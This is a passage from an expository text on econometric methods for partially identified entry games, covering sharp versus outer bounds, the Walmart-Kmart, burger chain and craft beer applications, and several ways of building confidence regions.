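| Walmart: intercept | −15.15 to 1.07 | −12.35 to −2.22 | 38% |
| Walmart: distance from Bentonville | −1.41 to −0.26 | −1.10 to −0.40 | 39% |
| Walmart: South | −0.26 to 0.97 | −0.11 to 0.62 | 41% |
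| Kmart: intercept | −19.53 to −5.48 | −16.87 to −8.89 | 43% |
| Kmart: Midwest | −0.18 to 0.50 | −0.10 to 0.33 | 37% |
| Computing time | 112.3 seconds | 14,060.9 seconds | |

The sharp ranges are 20 to 51 per cent narrower, and this changes the conclusion for three parameters. The single-outcome range for the effect of competition ends at zero, so it is consistent with the chains having no effect on each other, while the sampled sharp range excludes zero. The single-outcome ranges for retail sales per person and for Walmart's intercept also include zero, but the sampled sharp range is entirely positive for retail sales and entirely negative for the intercept. However, the random search can miss the edges of the region, so the true sharp ranges may be somewhat wider than the table shows.

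The sharp search took 125 times as long, even though it used only five inequalities per combination of characteristics instead of four. It took longer because the problem was no longer convex, so Koh replaced the solver with a search that continued until it had collected 10 million acceptable points. A search for only the ends of the nine ranges might have taken much less time, so the factor of 125 depends partly on the choice of search.

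Koh also estimated models that assume a selection rule. Three of them, in the style of Berry, assume respectively that the more profitable chain moves first, that Walmart does, and that Kmart does. All three put the effect of competition at about −0.12. The sampled sharp region includes an effect seven times as large. One reason may be that the region also includes correlations of up to 0.86 between the two chains' shocks. If some counties attract both chains for reasons that the researcher cannot see, the chains will often appear together even when they hurt each other badly.

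### Three burger chains

In the second application, McDonald's, Burger King and Wendy's each choose zero, one, or two or more outlets in each of 55,158 urban census tracts in 2019. Chain i earns

y_i(δ_i − η_i y_i − Σ Δ_ij y_j + σλ + ε_i),

where y_i is its number of outlets, δ_i depends on the tract's restaurants and on the chain's presence in the rest of the county, η_i measures how quickly returns fall as the chain adds outlets, and Δ_ij is the harm from each outlet of rival j.

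A first outlet raises profit if the shock ε_i is above η_i + ΣΔ_ij y_j − δ_i − σλ, and a second raises it further if ε_i is above the same expression with 3η_i in place of η_i. One outlet is the best choice when ε_i falls between these limits, and the logistic distribution again gives a formula for the probability that it does.

The game has 27 outcomes and the characteristics take 16 combinations, so there are at most 432 bounds on single outcomes, while the full list would have 134 million inequalities for each combination. Koh's program computed ranges for all 18 parameters in 79 minutes on six processes, or 7.8 hours of computing.

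Ten more restaurants in a tract raise a chain's payoff by 0.52 to 0.63 standard deviations of the total payoff shock. All six effects of one chain on another are harmful, but their ranges overlap too much to rank the effects. For example, a Burger King outlet lowers McDonald's payoff by 0.30 to 0.61, and a Wendy's outlet lowers Burger King's by 0.07 to 0.41.

Under the bounds, the correlation between the chains' shocks is also at least 0.96. Koh finds this plausible, because a tract that suits one burger chain probably suits the others. The high correlation may also come partly from the coarse data. The number of restaurants in a tract ranges from 0 to 311, but the model only distinguishes tracts with many from tracts with few, so the common shock has to account for the rest of the variation.

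### One decision at a time

Koh's bounds discard the information on how often an outcome or a group of outcomes must occur at least. Fan and Yang discard more, in order to handle games that are too large even for Koh's method. They look at one decision of one firm and ignore which rivals it met. Entry is certain if the firm would make money against all its rivals, and impossible if it would lose money even alone. With two firms that hurt each other, this gives

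Pr(x_jβ_j + θ_j + ε_j > 0) ≤ Pr(firm j enters) ≤ Pr(x_jβ_j + ε_j > 0).

In the example, each firm enters in 38.7 per cent of markets. Fan and Yang's lower bound therefore requires Φ(θ_j) ≤ 0.387, or θ_j ≤ −0.29, and their upper bound always holds. These bounds imply that competition hurts each firm, but they don't limit how much. The Ciliberto-Tamer bounds are always at least as tight, and here they put θ_j between −1.33 and −0.60.

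The bounds assume only level-1 rationality, so they remain valid when a game has no pure-strategy equilibrium and when firms are unsure of their rivals' profits. They are also much faster to compute. With eight firms, one evaluation of the test statistic took 0.13 seconds, compared with 24 minutes for the Ciliberto-Tamer bounds.

Fan and Yang apply the method to craft beer in California, where their 2016 sample had 26 breweries and 95 craft products. If each product is either on sale in a market or not, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible outcomes. For each product in each market, the method requires only the profit that the product would add if no other product were on sale and the profit it would add if all the others were. These profits come from a separate model of demand and prices. The bounds are tight when products differ a lot, because rivals then have less effect on a product's profit.

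Fan and Yang use the estimates to simulate a merger in which the largest mainstream brewery buys three large craft breweries. New firms enter, but the merged firm drops more products than the others add. If the merger also lowers the craft breweries' fixed costs, variety rises, but consumers are worse off in both cases.

Revealed preference is another way to avoid solving the game. A 2015 article by Ariel Pakes, Jack Porter, Kate Ho and Joy Ishii starts from the observation that a firm must have expected to earn at least as much from its choice as from any alternative. Averaging this comparison over many markets gives inequalities for the payoff parameters without assuming a distribution for the errors.

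Fan and Yang note that studies of this kind typically assume the errors average zero. This is reasonable for mistakes in the researcher's measure of profit, but payoff shocks that the firms know do not average zero among entrants, because firms enter where their shocks are high. In the worked data, firm 1 faces a rival in 6.5 per cent of the markets it enters. If the researcher ignores the shocks, firm 1's average profit in those it enters is 0.065θ_1, which must not be negative, so θ_1 ≥ 0. Where firm 1 stays out, the profit it gives up must not be positive on average, so θ_1 ≤ 0. Only zero satisfies both conditions, but the true value is −1. Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by using comparisons in which the shocks cancel. Even then, the approach does not recover the distribution of the shocks, which Fan and Yang estimate and need for their merger simulation.

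### Outcome shares from a sample

With a finite sample, the sharp set computed from the raw shares can be empty even if the model is right. The two-firm game without characteristics predicts that neither firm enters in exactly a quarter of markets, whatever θ is. If neither firm enters in 128 markets out of 500, the share is 25.6 per cent, which violates P(0,0) ≤ 1/4 for every θ. The researcher has to relax the inequalities enough to allow for chance.

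Sampling error is separate from the uncertainty about the selection rule. If the two firms are alike and θ = −1, both enter in 2.5 per cent of markets. A sample of 500 markets will usually contain between 6 and 19 where both enter, which corresponds to values of θ between about −1.23 and −0.86. With a hundred times as many markets, this range would be about a tenth as wide. If the firms may differ, the interval from −1.33 to −0.60 remains however large the sample, because it comes from the unknown selection rule.

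Koh replaces each observed share with a lower confidence limit, chosen so that all the limits hold simultaneously in 99 per cent of samples. Many outcomes are rare for the burger chains, so Koh uses exact binomial limits and drops an inequality when its limit is zero. The limits do not depend on θ, so the problem stays convex.

A 95 per cent confidence region can be built to contain either the true parameter value or the whole identified set in 95 per cent of samples. A region of the second kind also contains the true value at least that often. Suppose the identified set is a long interval with estimated ends. The true value can be near only one end, so a region for it needs to extend about 1.64 standard errors beyond each end. A region for the whole set can fail at both ends, so it needs to extend about 1.96. Most researchers prefer the narrower region because only one value is true. Koh's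 limits cover the whole outer set, because if every limit is below the true share, every value that satisfies the true inequalities stays in the region.

### Four ways to build a region

In 2013, Donald Andrews and Xiaoxia Shi proposed a method for characteristics x that vary continuously, where hardly any two markets share the same x. They multiply each inequality by a nonnegative function of x, such as an indicator for markets with a population between two limits, and average over the markets. The averages over all possible ranges together contain the same information as the inequality at every x. A fixed number of ranges loses some of that information, so the number has to grow with the sample. The researcher tests each candidate θ, and those that pass form the confidence region for the true value.

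Using the sharp list of inequalities also makes it harder for any single violation to reject a candidate parameter value. *Inference on causal and structural parameters using many moment inequalities* (2013) compares 16 Ciliberto-Tamer inequalities with 254 sharp ones in a three-firm game. If a researcher splits a 5 per cent error rate equally among the inequalities, rejecting a candidate requires a violation of 2.7 standard errors with 16 inequalities and 3.5 with 254. In a small sample, fewer inequalities can therefore give a narrower confidence region, which is one reason to remove redundant ones first.

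Henry and colleagues cover the whole identified set and need the statistical step only once:

1. Draw many new samples by keeping each market's characteristics and redrawing its outcome from the estimated shares.
2. For each new sample and each x, add up the amounts by which the new shares fall short of the original ones, counting only outcomes with a shortfall. This sum equals the largest shortfall for any set of outcomes, so nobody has to list the sets.
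3. Discard the 5 per cent of samples in which the largest sum across all x is highest.
4. Allow each inequality to fail by the largest shortfall for its set of outcomes among the remaining samples.

The researcher then tests each θ against these fixed margins, without any further statistics. In simulations of the partnership game, the regions usually contained the identified set more often than intended. When each equilibrium was equally likely to be selected, regions designed to contain the set in 90 per cent of samples did so in more than 99 per cent. But with only 100 observations and a rule that always selected the equilibrium with the most investment, regions designed for 99 per cent contained it in 94 per cent.

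Chen and colleagues build their regions from a likelihood, treating the selection probabilities as additional unknown parameters. Every point of the identified set then has the same likelihood, so the likelihood function has a flat top instead of a single peak and cannot be used to tell which point is true. To find where the flat top ends, they draw many parameter values at random, with probability proportional to the likelihood times a prior weight, and compute the likelihood of each draw. The confidence region consists of all values with a likelihood above the level that 95 per cent of the draws exceed.

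For a single parameter, a simpler confidence region keeps every value at which twice the log-likelihood, maximised over the other parameters, is within 3.84 of its peak. In their simulations, the resulting intervals were hardly longer than intervals designed to cover only the true value. They also apply the method to an airline entry game with 17 parameters. The method is a good choice for small games, but as Molinari notes, it requires a selection rule that depends only on observed characteristics.

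These three methods are accurate only in large samples, and the usual versions assume that markets are independent of each other. Li and Henry (2022), in *Finite-Sample Inference in Partially Identified and Incomplete Models*, require neither large samples nor independence. For a candidate θ, they draw one set of payoff shocks for each market in the data. They then pair the observed markets with the simulated ones to minimize the total mismatch, where a pair has zero mismatch if the observed outcome could be an equilibrium at the simulated shocks. A large minimum total is evidence against θ. At the true θ, the shocks that the firms actually faced are one more draw from the same distribution, so Li and Henry can compute the cut-off by simulation too.

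The resulting region contains the true value with at least the stated probability in a sample of any size, however the selection rule links different markets. This matters because a researcher who assumes nothing about selection cannot reasonably assume that firms in one market never copy firms in another. In a simulation of consumer choice, one selection rule made the observations dependent. Under that rule, a method designed for independent data rejected the true value too often, but the method used to construct this region did not.

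The method requires a new test statistic and a new cut-off at every candidate θ. Li and Henry therefore start with a cruder test that uses the same cut-off for every θ, and search only among the values that pass it. They apply the method to the data from Ciliberto, Murry and Tamer's 2021 study of airline entry and prices.

### A narrow region from a wrong model

Suppose a researcher analyses the two-firm game under the usual assumption that a monopolist's average profit is zero, and observes the shares (0.20, 0.37, 0.37, 0.06). The bounds on single outcomes require Φ(θ_1) and Φ(θ_2) each to be at most 0.26 and their product to be at least 0.06. Each θ must then lie between −0.74 and −0.64, which looks like a very precise estimate.

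No θ fits, because the model predicts that 25 per cent of markets are empty, but only 20 per cent are. The upper bounds on single outcomes miss this because they never reject a model for predicting an outcome too often. The data could come from markets in which a monopolist earns 0.13 on average and each θ is −0.82, in which case the narrow interval would exclude the true value.

Kédagni and colleagues describe this danger and stress that better statistics cannot remove it. A confidence region for an outer set can have exactly the right coverage and still mislead, because the outer set itself is wrong. Their example is a program, based on Andrews and Shi's method, that lets the user choose how many functions of x to use. If the model is wrong, two researchers who choose different functions can get narrow regions that do not overlap, and the regions can differ more widely the further the model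 is from the truth.

One proposed remedy for models that the data reject is to drop as few assumptions as possible until some parameter value fits. The researcher does this in every possible way and reports all the values that fit in at least one case. If one group of observations implies a parameter between 3 and 4 and another implies one between 1 and 2, the researcher reports both intervals. The researcher can still conclude that the parameter is positive, but not that it exceeds 2.5.

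Koh uses the outer set as a first screen, then searches inside it for sharp values. This misses no sharp values and also tests the model. In the example above, a researcher who searched between −0.74 and −0.64 would find no sharp values and would learn that the model is wrong. For Walmart and Kmart, the second search found values that satisfy the sharp inequalities, so the data do not reject that model. Koh did not run a sharp search for the burger chains, so the narrow ranges there depend on the model being right.
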